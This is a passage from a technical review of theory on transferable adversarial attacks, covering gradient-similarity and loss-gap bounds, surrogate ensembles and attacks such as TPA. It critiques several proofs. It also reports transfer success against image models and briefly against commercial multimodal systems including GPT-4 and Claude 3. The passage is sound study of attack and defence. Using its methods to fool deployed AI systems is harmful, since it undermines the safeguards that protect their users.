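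$$\Pr(\text{transfer}) \ge 1 - \eta_F - \eta_G - \alpha - \Pr(G(x')=y).$$

Only the last term is unknown. Let $u_F$ and $u_G$ be the two input gradients at the clean image, rescaled to length 1. The components of $\delta$ along them are $\delta\cdot u_F$ and $\delta\cdot u_G$, and each lies between $-\varepsilon$ and $\varepsilon$.

The second-order Taylor inequality connects these climbs to the labels. For the target,

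$$\ell_G(x',y) \ge \ell_G(x,y) + \|\nabla_x\ell_G(x,y)\|_2\,(\delta\cdot u_G) - \tfrac{\beta}{2}\varepsilon^2 .$$

If the target still outputs $y$, then $\ell_G(x',y)$ is no larger than the target's loss for any other label. Rearranging gives $\delta\cdot u_G \le c_G$. For the surrogate, the upper half of the Taylor inequality shows that if $\delta\cdot u_F < c_F$, the label stays unchanged, which happens with probability at most $\alpha$.

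A lemma then carries the climb from one model to the other. Two unit vectors with cosine $S$ are a distance $\sqrt{2-2S}$ apart, because

$$\|u_F-u_G\|_2^2 = 1 + 1 - 2\,u_F\cdot u_G = 2-2S .$$

A perturbation of length at most ε therefore has climbs that differ by at most $\varepsilon\sqrt{2-2S}$. Using the smallest cosine makes this hold for every image, so except with probability at most $\alpha$, the climb on the target is at least

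$$a = c_F - \varepsilon\sqrt{2-2S_{\min}} .$$

The last step uses Markov's inequality, by which a quantity that is never negative reaches a level $k>0$ with probability at most its average divided by $k$. The quantity here is the shortfall $\varepsilon - \delta\cdot u_G$. It can be as large as $2\varepsilon$ in the exceptional cases and is at most $\varepsilon - a$ otherwise, so its average is at most

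$$2\varepsilon\alpha + (\varepsilon-a)(1-\alpha) = \varepsilon(1+\alpha) - a(1-\alpha).$$

The target keeps its label only if the shortfall is at least $\varepsilon-c_G$. The probability of this is at most the average shortfall divided by $\varepsilon-c_G$, and substituting for $a$ gives the theorem.

The argument does not depend on how the attacker found $\delta$, so the theorem covers single-step attacks, long searches and $\ell_\infty$ attacks, provided $\varepsilon$ is an upper limit on the perturbation's $\ell_2$ length.

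### What makes the lower bound positive

Suppose that ε is 0.5, the attack fails on the surrogate 2% of the time, and the surrogate misclassifies no clean inputs while the target misclassifies 5% of them. Let $c_F$ be 0.45 and $c_G$ be 0.1. These invented numbers favour the theorem, and they give the following guarantees.

| Minimum cosine | Angle | Guaranteed joint transfer probability |
|---|---|---|
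| 1 | 0° | 76% |
| 0.98 | 11° | 51% |
| 0.9 | 26° | 21% |
| 0.8 | 37° | none (the formula gives −2%) |

The guarantee disappears by the time the angle between the gradients reaches 37 degrees, and the values in the table are for a surrogate that is much harder to fool than the target. Lowering $c_F$ to 0.1, the same as $c_G$, makes the formula negative even for perfectly aligned gradients.

This follows from the form of the bound. If the attack never fails on the surrogate and neither model makes clean errors, the bound is positive only when

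$$c_F - \varepsilon\sqrt{2-2S_{\min}} > c_G .$$

Suppose the surrogate and the target are the same model. Every successful attack then transfers, so the true probability is one. But $c_F$ is the minimum of the required climbs with the curvature allowance subtracted, and $c_G$ is the maximum of the same climbs with the allowance added. $c_F$ therefore can't exceed $c_G$, and the theorem gives no guarantee.

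The proof loses this information early. It uses the attack's success only to infer that the step climbed at least $c_F$, the amount the easiest image requires, and then checks whether that climb would be enough for the target's hardest image. Comparing the two models image by image would avoid the problem, but the bound would no longer reduce to a few constants.

### The lower bound for targeted attacks

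A targeted attack has to reduce the loss for a chosen label $y_t$, so the perturbation should travel downhill and the signs change. *TRS* gives the bound

$$(1-\alpha) - (\eta_F+\eta_G) - \frac{\varepsilon(1+\alpha) + c_F(1-\alpha)}{c_G+\varepsilon} - \frac{\varepsilon(1-\alpha)}{c_G+\varepsilon}\sqrt{2-2S_{\min}},$$

with

$$c_F = \max_x \frac{\min_{y}\ell_F(x',y) - \ell_F(x,y_t) + \beta\varepsilon^2/2}{\|\nabla_x\ell_F(x,y_t)\|_2},$$

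$$c_G = \min_x \frac{\min_{y}\ell_G(x',y) - \ell_G(x,y_t) - \beta\varepsilon^2/2}{\|\nabla_x\ell_G(x,y_t)\|_2}.$$

Both constants are usually negative, since the loss for $y_t$ is high on the clean image and has to fall. A $c_G$ of $-0.3$ means a descent of 0.3 is enough to make the target model output $y_t$ on every image. The proof has the same four steps, but takes $u_F$ and $u_G$ from the gradients for $y_t$ and requires $c_G > -\varepsilon$.

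In this form the theorem is vacuous for every pair of models. The cause is a small detail: the inner minimum runs over all labels, including $y_t$ itself. The smallest loss at $x'$ is therefore never more than the loss for $y_t$, and the Taylor inequality limits that loss in turn:

$$\min_y \ell_G(x',y) \;\le\; \ell_G(x',y_t) \;\le\; \ell_G(x,y_t) + \|\nabla_x\ell_G(x,y_t)\|_2\,(\delta\cdot u_G) + \tfrac{\beta}{2}\varepsilon^2 .$$

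Rearranging gives $c_G \le \delta\cdot u_G$ for every image. The average of $\delta\cdot u_G$ is then at least $c_G$ too, so the fraction from Markov's inequality,

$$\frac{\mathbb{E}[\delta\cdot u_G]+\varepsilon}{c_G+\varepsilon},$$

is at least one. The two fractions in the theorem add up to at least this much. Subtracting them leaves at most $-(\alpha+\eta_F+\eta_G)$, which is never above zero.

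A model outputs $y_t$ when its loss for $y_t$ is below its smallest loss for any other label, so the inner minimum should exclude $y_t$, as the untargeted theorem excludes $y$. The proof then works without further changes. Like the untargeted bound, the corrected bound can be positive, but only when the surrogate is harder to fool than the target.

### The upper bound

An upper bound is more useful to a defender, who wants a guarantee that attacks rarely transfer. This theorem needs the gradient bound $B$ for both models as well as β-smoothness. It uses $S_{\max}$, the largest cosine over every input and label, and the average clean losses $\xi_F$ and $\xi_G$. For a targeted attack, $\ell_{\min}$ is the smallest loss that either model assigns to $y_t$ on any clean input. The joint transfer probability is then at most

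$$\frac{\xi_F+\xi_G}{\ell_{\min} - \varepsilon B\left(1+\sqrt{\frac{1+S_{\max}}{2}}\right) - \beta\varepsilon^2},$$

provided that the denominator is positive.

The untargeted theorem has the same formula, except that $\ell_{\min}$ is the smallest loss either model assigns to any wrong label on an image from the data distribution.

The targeted definition is stricter than it needs to be. If the possible inputs include a clear image of the target class, the loss for $y_t$ is close to zero on that image and the denominator is negative. But the proof only concerns images with some other true label, so restricting $\ell_{\min}$ to those images is safe.

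### Proof of the upper bound

The idea is that no perturbation can align well with two divergent gradients at once. Suppose the angle between the unit vectors $u_F$ and $u_G$ is $\theta$. The angles from $\delta$ to the two vectors must add up to at least $\theta$, so one of them is at least $\theta/2$. The half-angle formula $\cos(\theta/2)=\sqrt{(1+\cos\theta)/2}$ then gives

$$\min(\delta\cdot u_F,\;\delta\cdot u_G) \;\le\; \varepsilon\sqrt{\frac{1+S_{\max}}{2}} .$$

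Another proof uses no angles. The smaller of $\delta\cdot u_F$ and $\delta\cdot u_G$ is at most their average, $\delta\cdot(u_F+u_G)/2$, and $u_F+u_G$ has length $\sqrt{2+2S}$.

For orthogonal gradients, the limit is $0.71\varepsilon$. An attacker can reach it by moving in the direction halfway between the two gradients, so orthogonality reduces the climb on each model by only 29% compared with attacking that model alone.

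Now suppose that a targeted attack transfers, and say that the surrogate is the model with the smaller climb. Here $u_F$ comes from the gradient for the true label $y$. The loss for $y$ can't rise by much:

$$\ell_F(x',y) \le \ell_F(x,y) + \varepsilon B\sqrt{\frac{1+S_{\max}}{2}} + \frac{\beta}{2}\varepsilon^2 .$$

The loss for $y_t$ can't fall by much either. The proof has no information about the direction of its gradient, so it allows the largest possible fall:

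$$\ell_F(x',y_t) \ge \ell_F(x,y_t) - \varepsilon B - \frac{\beta}{2}\varepsilon^2 .$$

The surrogate outputs $y_t$ only if $\ell_F(x',y_t) \le \ell_F(x',y)$. Combining the three inequalities gives

$$\ell_F(x,y) \ge \ell_{\min} - \varepsilon B\left(1+\sqrt{\frac{1+S_{\max}}{2}}\right) - \beta\varepsilon^2 ,$$

so the surrogate must already have had a high loss on the clean image. Markov's inequality limits how often this happens to $\xi_F$ divided by the right-hand side. If the target has the smaller climb, the same argument applies with $\xi_G$, and adding the two cases completes the proof. For an untargeted attack, the wrong labels that the two models output may differ, but nothing else changes.

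This proof does not assume that the attacker computed $\delta$ on the surrogate, so the upper bound also holds against an attacker who knows both models and attacks them together, as in an ensemble attack.

### How much similarity and smoothness change the upper bound

The table shows the upper bound for an invented example with a budget of 0.5, a gradient bound of 4, an average clean loss of 0.05 for each model, and an $\ell_{\min}$ of 3.9, which means neither model gives $y_t$ a score above about 2% on any clean image.

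| Maximum cosine | β = 0 | β = 0.4 | β = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 11% | 13% | 15% |
| 0 | 21% | 26% | 42% |
| 0.2 | 29% | 40% | 99% |
| 0.5 | 60% | vacuous | does not apply |

The bound is very sensitive here because the denominator is close to zero. The cosine has only a small effect on the factor $1+\sqrt{(1+S_{\max})/2}$, which falls by 15%, from 2 for parallel gradients to 1.71 for orthogonal ones.

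A simpler bound puts this in perspective. Moving by ε changes any loss by at most $\varepsilon B$, so an attack that makes the surrogate switch from $y$ to $y_t$ requires $\ell_F(x,y) \ge \ell_{\min}-2\varepsilon B$. By Markov's inequality, the probability of this is at most

$$\frac{\xi_F}{\ell_{\min}-2\varepsilon B}$$

when the denominator is positive. This involves neither the target nor β, and it limits white-box attacks on the surrogate as well as transfer. If $\ell_{\min}$ in the example were 5, it would give 5%. The theorem would give 7% for orthogonal gradients and β = 0.4, so the extra machinery would make the bound worse.

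The theorem can only add something in a narrow range. Consider an attack that always fools a surrogate with no clean errors. The simpler bound can't be below one in this case, so $\ell_{\min}$ is at most $2\varepsilon B+\xi_F$. For the theorem to give less than one, $\ell_{\min}$ has to exceed the two penalty terms plus $\xi_F+\xi_G$. Both conditions can hold only if

$$\varepsilon B\left(1-\sqrt{\frac{1+S_{\max}}{2}}\right) > \beta\varepsilon^2 + \xi_G .$$

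With orthogonal gradients, β therefore has to be below $0.29B/\varepsilon$. This condition is necessary but doesn't guarantee a useful bound. The ripple models far exceed this limit. Their gradient bound is about 10, so a budget of 0.1 would require β below 29, but their β is 10,000. Their maximum cosine is also 1, because the ripples are flat at their crests, where both gradients are $(1,0)$.

### The interpretation in *TRS*

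*TRS* draws two main conclusions from the theorems. The first is that greater transfer is associated with greater gradient similarity. It summarises the lower bound as $C - k\sqrt{1-S_{\min}}$, where $C$ and $k$ are positive, so the bound rises as the gradients become more alike. The upper bound rises with $S_{\max}$ because a larger cosine similarity makes its denominator smaller.

The second conclusion is that the bounds are closer together for smoother models. A smaller β raises the lower bound, by raising $C$ and lowering $k$, and it also lowers the upper bound. Gradient similarity then predicts more precisely how often attacks transfer. A smaller $B$ tightens the upper bound too. *TRS* concludes that an ensemble's base models should be smooth as well as have dissimilar gradients, and it bases a training method on this.

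The algebra supports both directions of change if everything else stays fixed. This is a strong condition because training a model to be smoother may also change its accuracy, gradient lengths and how easy it is to attack. The two bounds also use different cosines. Two models' gradients may be nearly parallel at one input and nearly opposite at another, which makes $S_{\max}$ close to 1 and $S_{\min}$ close to $-1$. Both bounds are then at their weakest, whatever the average cosine is.

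Some of the supporting argument is weaker. The cosine and $c_G$ both involve both models, although *TRS* treats the cosine as the only term in the lower bound that does. $c_G$ depends on the target's losses at images that the attacker perturbed using the surrogate. *TRS* also describes $c_G$ as small because β is small compared with ε, but β and ε have different units and can't be meaningfully compared. The relevant comparison is between $\beta\varepsilon^2/2$ and $\varepsilon$ times the gradient's length, which are both changes in loss.

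For models with well-aligned gradients, a smaller β narrows the gap partly by increasing the amount of transfer that the lower bound guarantees. The case for smoothness as a defence therefore depends on the upper bound and on the designer keeping the models' gradients dissimilar at every input.

*Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (2026) uses the same kind of smoothness argument to compare two ways of matching groups of image patches when computing an attack. It assumes that the surrogate separates corresponding groups from the rest by a clear gap, and that the victim model's gradient agrees better with the corresponding pairs. If the errors in both are small enough, it proves that the better method's matching direction has a larger dot product with the victim's gradient, by at least some $\kappa > 0$. If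 patch matching has weight $\lambda$, the victim's gradient is $L$-Lipschitz and update directions have length at most $D$, then one step of size $t$ with the better method increases the victim's alignment with the attacker's chosen image by at least $t\lambda\kappa - Lt^2D^2$ more than a step with the other method.

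## Bounds from the gap between two models' losses

The ripple models in the previous section have gradients that point in nearly opposite directions, but attacks transfer between them because their losses never differ by more than 0.02. Another group of theorems measures this kind of difference instead of the angle between the gradients. Write

$$D(x,y) = \ell_G(x,y) - \ell_F(x,y)$$

for the loss gap. The target's loss on the perturbed image $x'$ is exactly $\ell_F(x',y) + D(x',y)$. If an attacker raises the surrogate's loss to 3 on a two-label problem, the target mislabels the image whenever the gap at $x'$ is above $-2.31$.

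The difficulty is that $D$ contains the target's loss, which the attacker can't see. If both losses are β-smooth, the gap at $x'$ is limited by quantities at the clean image:

$$|D(x',y)| \le |D(x,y)| + \varepsilon\,\|g_G-g_F\|_2 + \beta\varepsilon^2 .$$

But this bound still depends on the cosine, which the loss gap was meant to replace, because the length of $g_G-g_F$ depends on the cosine as well as on the two gradients' lengths. For the ripple models with a budget of 0.1, the bound allows a gap of 102. A useful bound has to control the gap in some other way, and each of the following attempts relies on a different assumption about the unseen target.

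### A bound without gradients

The simplest attempt at a bound, in an appendix to *TRS*, assumes only that the target is accurate. It concerns labels instead of losses, and measures an attack by how much the attack changes the distribution of images. *TRS* calls an attack ρ-conservative if the total variation distance between the distributions of clean and perturbed images is at most ρ. This distance is the largest difference between the two distributions' probabilities for the same set of images.

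If such an attack fools the surrogate with probability at least $1-\alpha$, then

$$\Pr(G(x')\ne y) \;\ge\; 1-\alpha-\eta_F-\eta_G-\rho ,$$

where $\eta_F$ and $\eta_G$ are again the clean error rates. Two models can disagree on a clean image only if at least one of them is wrong, so they disagree with probability at most $\eta_F+\eta_G$. The images on which they disagree form a fixed set, and the attack can raise the probability of landing in that set by at most ρ. Whenever the attack fools the surrogate and the target agrees with the surrogate, it fools the target too. *TRS* states the result for two labels, but this argument works for any number.

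The theorem doesn't require the models to be smooth, and it applies to models without gradients, such as decision trees. If the two models have error rates of 2% and 5%, the attack fails on the surrogate 2% of the time, and ρ is 0.1, the theorem guarantees that the target mislabels at least 81% of perturbed images.

Real attacks have a ρ well above 0.1, because total variation ignores how far an image moves. The background of a handwritten digit is usually exactly black, so an attack that brightens every background pixel by 0.001 produces images that almost never occur in the clean data, and ρ is close to 1. Any detector of adversarial examples also gives a lower bound on ρ. If it flags 90% of perturbed images and 5% of clean ones, ρ is at least 0.85.

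A more basic problem is that the bound is vacuous whenever every image has one correct label and the attack doesn't change it, as the usual idea of an adversarial example requires. The set of images that the surrogate mislabels contains a clean image with probability $\eta_F$ and a perturbed one with probability at least $1-\alpha$, so ρ is at least $1-\alpha-\eta_F$. Substituting this into the theorem leaves a guarantee of at most $-\eta_G$, which is never positive.

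The theorem can be informative for attacks that change the correct label. If 8s and 9s are equally common and an attacker swaps each 8 for a genuine 9 and each 9 for a genuine 8, then ρ is zero and any two accurate models both give answers that count as wrong under the original labels. The theorem explains transfer only in this kind of case, although *TRS* presents it as an explanation of why transfer should succeed in practice.

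### A bound on the squared loss gap

Fan, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Transferability Bound Theory*, bound the loss gap itself. They split the target's loss into the surrogate's loss at $x'$, which the attacker controls, and the gap $D(x',y)$. Their theorem states that for small perturbations

$$\begin{aligned}
\mathbb{E}\big[D(x',y)^2\big] \;\le\;\; & \mathbb{E}\big[D(x,y)^2 + C\,\|\delta\|_2^2\,\|\nabla_x D(x,y)\|_2^2\big] \\
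& +\,(1+C)\;\mathbb{E}\big[\|\delta\|_2^2\,\|\nabla_x\ell_F(x',y)\|_2^2\big] \\
& +\,2\;\mathbb{E}\Big[\|\delta\|_2^2\,\textstyle\sum_i \big|H_{ii}(x',y)\big|\Big] .
\end{aligned}$$

Here $H_{ii}$ is the second derivative of the surrogate's loss with respect to pixel $i$, and $C$ depends on how the probability density of natural images changes between $x$ and $x'$.

The first line compares the two models' losses and gradients on clean images. Fan and colleagues expect its value to be small because both models label clean images well. They conclude that a surrogate needs to predict like the target on clean images but doesn't need the same architecture or training data. This conclusion is stronger than the formula supports. For the ripple models and a step of 0.1, the gradient part of this line averages $2C$, although the squared gap never exceeds 0.0004.

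The second line contains the surrogate's gradient at the adversarial example, which Fan and colleagues treat as the measure of flatness. Many attacks look for flat adversarial examples, by analogy with the idea that a model generalises better if its training loss stays low when its weights change slightly.

The third line contains the curvature and is the basis for their main claim that flatness alone doesn't determine transfer. They illustrate it with the function $\sin(x^2)$. Its slope is zero at $x=0$, $x\approx1.25$ and $x\approx2.80$, but the magnitude of its second derivative at those points is 2, 6.3 and 31.4, respectively. An attack that only reduced the slope could stop at any of them.

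This depends partly on how flatness is defined. If it means that the loss changes little throughout a neighbourhood, the sharp peak at 2.80 isn't flat, even though the slope there is zero. The claim also concerns an upper limit on the gap, and a large curvature term would raise that limit without showing that the gap itself is larger.

### Gaps in the proof

The proof starts from the approximation $D(x')\approx D(x)+\nabla_x D(x')\cdot\delta$. It then has to limit the squared distance between the two models' gradients at $x'$, which equals

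$$\|\nabla_x\ell_G\|_2^2 + \|\nabla_x\ell_F\|_2^2 - 2\,\nabla_x\ell_G\cdot\nabla_x\ell_F .$$

Fan and colleagues assume that the dot product is never negative, because attacks on the surrogate usually have some effect on the target. The theorem therefore relies on an assumption about gradient alignment, although the cosine doesn't appear in the result. They also assume that the surrogate is built from linear layers and ReLU units and that the target's loss at $x'$ is no higher than the surrogate's.

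The curvature term comes from integrating the dot product by parts. Under the proof's assumptions it has a minus sign, so more curvature would make the bound smaller. The last step replaces the term with its absolute value and a plus sign, which is a valid way to loosen an upper bound but isn't necessary. If the dot product is never negative, one can drop it, and the curvature disappears from the theorem. The flatness term is then the only one left that depends on the perturbation's direction, which is the opposite of the paper's main conclusion.

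Other steps are wrong as written. One bounds $\|a\|^2-\|b\|^2$ above by $\|a-b\|^2$, which fails for $a=2$ and $b=1$. Another omits the cross term when squaring a sum. The proof also moves the whole distribution of images by a single $\delta$, whereas real attacks compute a separate perturbation for each image. A corollary gives the absolute difference between the surrogate's squared loss and the bound as a lower limit on the target's squared loss. If the surrogate's loss is 4, the target's is 3 and the bound is 1, this would require 9 to be at least 15. The correct statement is that the target's loss is at least the surrogate's loss minus the square root of the bound, if the bound holds for that image.

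The constant $C$ has a problem similar to ρ's. It is meant to be the largest value of $p(x)/p(x+\delta)$, where $p$ is the density of natural images. Fan and colleagues assume that adversarial images are rarer in nature than clean ones, so this ratio must be at least 1 and could be enormous, but their formula makes it at most 1. With a realistic ratio, we could infer very little about two models' agreement on adversarial images from their good agreement on clean ones.

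Some of these errors might only change the constants, but the theorem is about small perturbations, and the experiments allow every pixel to change by 16 brightness levels out of 255. On a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels with brightness scaled from 0 to 1, $\|\delta\|_2^2$ can reach 593, and it multiplies every term except the clean loss gap. Fan and colleagues reply that attacks move in small steps, and that the approximation stays accurate for each one. But the errors can add up from step to step, and the theorem has no term for this.

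### An attack based on the bound

Fan and colleagues used their analysis to build an attack called TPA. It raises the surrogate's loss while penalising the average length of the gradient at random points around the adversarial example. The exact update requires second derivatives, which TPA estimates from the difference between gradients at two nearby points.

They chose this penalty because they expected small gradients throughout a neighbourhood to imply low curvature, but this isn't always true. For example, a ripple of height 0.00001 that repeats as quickly as the earlier ones has slopes of at most 0.01 but a curvature of up to 10. Most of the justification for the penalty therefore has to come from experiments.

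They tested TPA on 10,000 ImageNet photographs. The table shows how often four attacks made different target models mislabel the perturbed images when the surrogate was ResNet50, a convolutional network. MI averages gradients over successive steps, RAP looks for adversarial examples whose loss stays high even after the small shift that lowers it most, and BSR shuffles and rotates blocks of the image while computing gradients.

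| Target | MI | RAP | BSR | TPA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet121 (convolutional) | 87.9% | 95.0% | 97.0% | 99.7% |
| ViT (transformer) | 43.1% | 62.6% | 82.3% | 93.5% |
| Swin (transformer) | 55.9% | 60.8% | 77.1% | 91.0% |
| Inception-v3, adversarially trained | 58.8% | 60.2% | 64.0% | 74.6% |

The advantage is largest where the target differs most from the surrogate. TPA also led in targeted attacks, but its success rates there were much lower, at 31.9% on DenseNet121 and 13.4% on ViT. In a smaller test on commercial systems, a volunteer rated how well each system's output for each of 100 attacked images matched the image. GPT-4 received one of the two lowest ratings on 56 images and Claude 3 on 62.

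These are strong results for an attack, but they don't test the theorem, because the experiments never compute the terms of the bound or compare them with measured loss gaps. TPA also flattens the loss around adversarial examples, so its success supports flatness at least as much as it counts against it. Flatness isn't enough by itself, because the loss is also flat around many clean images that a model labels with confidence. As the researchers raised the penalty's weight from 0.1 to 10, success rose and then fell. They attribute the fall to the attack no longer ensuring that examples in the flat region fooled the surrogate.

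### Bounds with a discrepancy term

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Deceptive Flatness*, include the difference between the models as an explicit term. Their concern is with adversarial examples that sit on a small flat patch surrounded by sharp changes in the loss, which they call deceptive flatness. They use two measures of flatness in a neighbourhood of radius $\xi$ around $x'$. The first, $\Psi_0$, is the largest drop in the surrogate's loss between $x'$ and any point in the neighbourhood. The second, $\Psi_1$, is $\xi$ times the length of the largest gradient there. Written for the ordinary loss, which the attacker wants to raise, their bound is

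$$\mathbb{E}\big[\ell_G(x'+v,y)\big] \;\ge\; \ell_F(x',y) - \big(w\Psi_0+(1-w)\Psi_1\big) - \Delta .$$

The average on the left is over random shifts $v$ within the neighbourhood, and $w$ is a weight between 0 and 1. The discrepancy $\Delta$ is the largest difference between the two models' losses anywhere in the neighbourhood.

The proof has two steps. Moving from $x'$ to a nearby point lowers the surrogate's loss by at most $\Psi_0$, by definition, and by at most $\Psi_1$, by the mean value theorem, so any weighted average of the two also bounds the drop. Switching from the surrogate to the target then lowers the loss by at most another $\Delta$. The proof doesn't use the target's gradient or require the models to be smooth.

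$\Delta$ can't be computed without the target, because it contains the target's loss. An attacker who could query the target for confidence scores could measure the gap at particular points, but the largest gap found would only be a lower bound on $\Delta$. Finding the true maximum would require searching a neighbourhood with hundreds of thousands of dimensions. An attacker with that much access could use the queries to attack the target directly.

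The flatness terms also do less than they seem to. The attacker submits $x'$ itself and not a random neighbour, and at $x'$ the same reasoning gives

$$\ell_G(x',y) \;\ge\; \ell_F(x',y) - \Delta .$$

This guarantee is stronger and contains no flatness term. The theorem has one only because it averages the target's loss over nearby images. Mixing the two measures doesn't improve the theorem either, since $\Psi_0$ is never larger than $\Psi_1$ and $w=1$ always gives the best bound.

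The experiments support the attack more than the theory behind it. With Inception-v3 as the surrogate, the method fooled Inception-v4 on 95.2% of 1,000 images, compared with 90.5% for PGN, an earlier attack that penalises the gradient's length. Against a vision transformer, the figures were 56.7% and 50.7%. But in the tested attack, the flatness terms have a weight of only about 0.003. The update also adds the full gradients at three neighbouring points. Zhang, Wang and colleagues introduced these because the original objective sometimes led in the wrong direction, and they greatly improved the results. Raising the loss at nearby points is another way to look for a broad peak, but the bound doesn't describe it.

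### Treating the target as a shifted surrogate

Flatness would matter at $x'$ if the target behaved like the surrogate on a slightly different image. Chen, Feng and colleagues (2024) make this idea explicit in *Enhancing Adversarial Transferability with Adversarial Weight Tuning*, where they model unseen targets as networks with the surrogate's architecture and slightly different weights. In their first proposition, they state that a small change to the weights has nearly the same effect on the output as some small change to the input.

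In a linear example, the surrogate's score is $3x_1+4x_2$ and the target's is $3.5x_1+4x_2$. Their scores on the image $(2,1)$ are 10 and 11. Moving the image to $(2.12, 1.16)$, a distance of 0.2, raises the surrogate's score to 11, the target's score on the original image.

If every plausible target matches the surrogate at some point within a distance $r$ of $x'$, then

$$\ell_G(x',y) \;\ge\; \min_{\|v\|_2\le r}\ell_F(x'+v,y).$$

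The attacker can estimate the right-hand side from the surrogate alone, and a flat region of high loss makes it large. The bound replaces the unknown discrepancy with an assumption about how far the target can be from the surrogate. It improves on a cosine bound because an attacker who knows $r$ doesn't need the target's gradients.

The proposition is too weak to justify that assumption. It covers only weight changes that shrink towards zero, for which the output of a continuous network barely changes, so a shift of zero already satisfies it. It gives no value of $r$ for two networks a realistic distance apart, and separately trained networks usually have very different weights. Even reordering the hidden units of one network moves its weights a long way without changing its predictions.

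Chen and colleagues use the idea to justify adjusting the surrogate's weights during the attack. At each step they tune the weights so that the loss on the current adversarial example and on the clean image stays low under the worst small change to the weights, then continue the attack on the tuned model. This requires no extra training data. They also report a correlation of 0.93 between the lengths of a model's gradients with respect to the input and to the weights, so they expect reducing one to reduce the other. Their attack improved average success over earlier methods by nearly 5% on convolutional targets and 10% on transformers. Many of these targets had a different architecture from the surrogate, a case the proposition does not cover.

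### Targets drawn from a distribution of models

A statistical approach considers the average loss over possible targets instead of the loss of one particular target. Yao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Model Ensemble in Transferable Adversarial Attack*, assume that training draws a model's weights $\theta$ at random from some distribution. The attacker has $N$ surrogates from this distribution, and the target is another draw. $L_P(x')$ is the average loss at $x'$ over all possible models, and $L_E(x')$ is the average over the $N$ surrogates. The attacker wants a large $L_P$ but can only maximise $L_E$.

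They define the transferability error as

$$TE = L_P(x^*) - L_P(x'),$$

where $x^*$ is the image with the highest $L_P$ within the perturbation budget. If $L_E$ and $L_P$ never differ by more than $d$, the transferability error is at most $2d$. The attacker's image has at least as high an $L_E$ as $x^*$, so it can only be worse on $L_P$ if the surrogates overstate its loss or understate the loss of $x^*$, and each of these mistakes is at most $d$.

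This error measures how much the attacker loses by having only $N$ surrogates, not how often the attack succeeds. If no perturbation within the budget can fool the models, the transfer rate is zero, but the error can be zero too.

For labels of $\pm1$ and squared loss, Yao and colleagues split the error into three parts. Let $f(\theta;x')$ be a model's output and $\bar f(x')$ its average over the distribution. Then

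$$TE = L_P(x^*) - \big(\bar f(x')-y\big)^2 - \mathrm{Var}_\theta\, f(\theta;x') .$$

They call the second part vulnerability and the third diversity. The formula follows from the standard decomposition of an average squared error into the squared error of the average plus the variance. They also prove a similar result for several labels with a different loss.

They conclude that an attacker should choose surrogates that are both strong and diverse, but the formula gives limited support for this. Its variance is over the same distribution that the target comes from, and the attacker doesn't choose the target. An attacker who uses more varied surrogates is in effect assuming a more varied population of targets, which also changes $L_P(x^*)$. More varied surrogates may well help by covering more of the models that the target could be, but that is a reason to match the target population rather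 than to maximise variance.

Higher variance can also coincide with less transfer. Suppose the true label is $+1$, a model is fooled when its output is negative, and the attacker chooses between two perturbations of the same image.

| | Perturbation A | Perturbation B |
|---|---|---|
| Models' outputs | all −0.2 | half 0.8, half −1.2 |
| Vulnerability | 1.44 | 1.44 |
| Diversity | 0 | 1 |
| Average loss | 1.44 | 2.44 |
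| Share of models fooled | 100% | 50% |

B ranks higher under the theory because its average loss is higher, but A fools twice as many models. If outputs must lie between $-1$ and $1$, the average loss reaches its maximum of 4 when every model outputs $-1$, so the variance is zero. Yao and colleagues acknowledge a trade-off between vulnerability and diversity, and in this bounded case the best attack has no diversity.

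A lower bound based on margins addresses the share of models fooled directly. The margin is $y f(\theta;x')$, which is negative when a model is wrong. If its average over the distribution is $-m$, with $m>0$, and its variance is $v$, Cantelli's inequality (a one-sided limit on how often a quantity strays far from its average) gives

$$\Pr_\theta\big(f(\theta;x')\text{ has the wrong sign}\big) \;\ge\; \frac{m^2}{m^2+v}.$$

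This bound guarantees 100% for A and only about 4% for B. Diversity lowers the attacker's guarantee, because a wide spread of margins allows for models that the attack doesn't fool.

### How many surrogates an attacker needs

The difference between $L_E$ and $L_P$ depends on how easily an attack can exploit the peculiarities of the particular surrogates. Yao and colleagues measure this with a version of Rademacher complexity, a standard tool for studying overfitting. Mark each surrogate $+1$ or $-1$ by a coin toss, then find the image that gives the highest loss on the models marked $+1$ and the lowest on those marked $-1$. The complexity is the average, over many sets of coin tosses, of

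$$\max_{(x,y)}\;\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N \sigma_i\,\ell\big(f(\theta_i;x),y\big),$$

where $\sigma_i$ is the mark on surrogate $i$. A high value means that images can fool almost any chosen subset of the surrogates while sparing the rest, so success on the whole set says little about a new model.

For networks with $l$ layers and inputs of length at most $R$, they prove that the complexity is at most

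$$\frac{\big(\sqrt{2l\ln2}+1\big)\,R\,T}{\sqrt N}.$$

$T$ is the product of the largest weight norms among the surrogates at each layer, where the norm is the square root of the sum of the squared weights. The result requires a loss that changes no faster than the model's output. More surrogates and smaller weights both reduce the limit. The effect of smaller weights agrees with Demontis and colleagues' finding that strongly regularised surrogates transfer better.

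The limit is weak unless there are many surrogates. With three layers, a norm of 2 at each layer and inputs of length 1, it is $24.3/\sqrt N$. Ten surrogates give 7.7, which is barely below the limit of 8 that holds for any number of surrogates because the networks' outputs can't exceed 8 in size. Reducing the limit to 0.1 would take about 59,000 surrogates. Smaller weights don't always help either. Halving the last layer's weights halves $T$ but doesn't change any model's predicted label, so an attack still fools the same models.

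The full upper bound on the transferability error adds a term for dependence between the surrogates, which matters because they share training data. Based on this bound, Yao and colleagues recommend using more surrogates, making them more diverse, and reducing their complexity if the attack is overfitting. They report that experiments with 54 models support this advice. The bound may still indicate which changes help, even where it is too large to guarantee anything.

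Wang and Farnia (2023) apply similar tools to new images instead of new models. They use the norms of the surrogate's layers to bound the difference between an attack's transfer rate on the surrogate's training images and its rate on unseen images. Yao and colleagues summarise the result as showing that surrogates with a smaller generalisation error produce more transferable adversarial examples. Both rates can be low even when the difference between them is small, so the bound alone doesn't show that attacks will transfer to the target.

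Unlike the cosine and discrepancy bounds, the statistical approach lets an attacker test its predictions without the target. Suppose the attacker fixes one adversarial example and then tries it on 20 models that weren't used to make it. If these models are independent draws from the target's distribution and the example fools all 20, the attacker can be 95% confident that it fools at least 86% of that distribution. The test requires no gradients, smoothness or limit on the weights.

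The result then depends on whether the target comes from the same distribution as the test models. Fan and colleagues point out that public image models mostly share similar training recipes, while commercial systems use more complicated ones and may include defences. Twenty public networks trained on ImageNet could all make the same mistake for a reason that doesn't apply to a commercial target, and testing more networks of the same kind would not reveal this.

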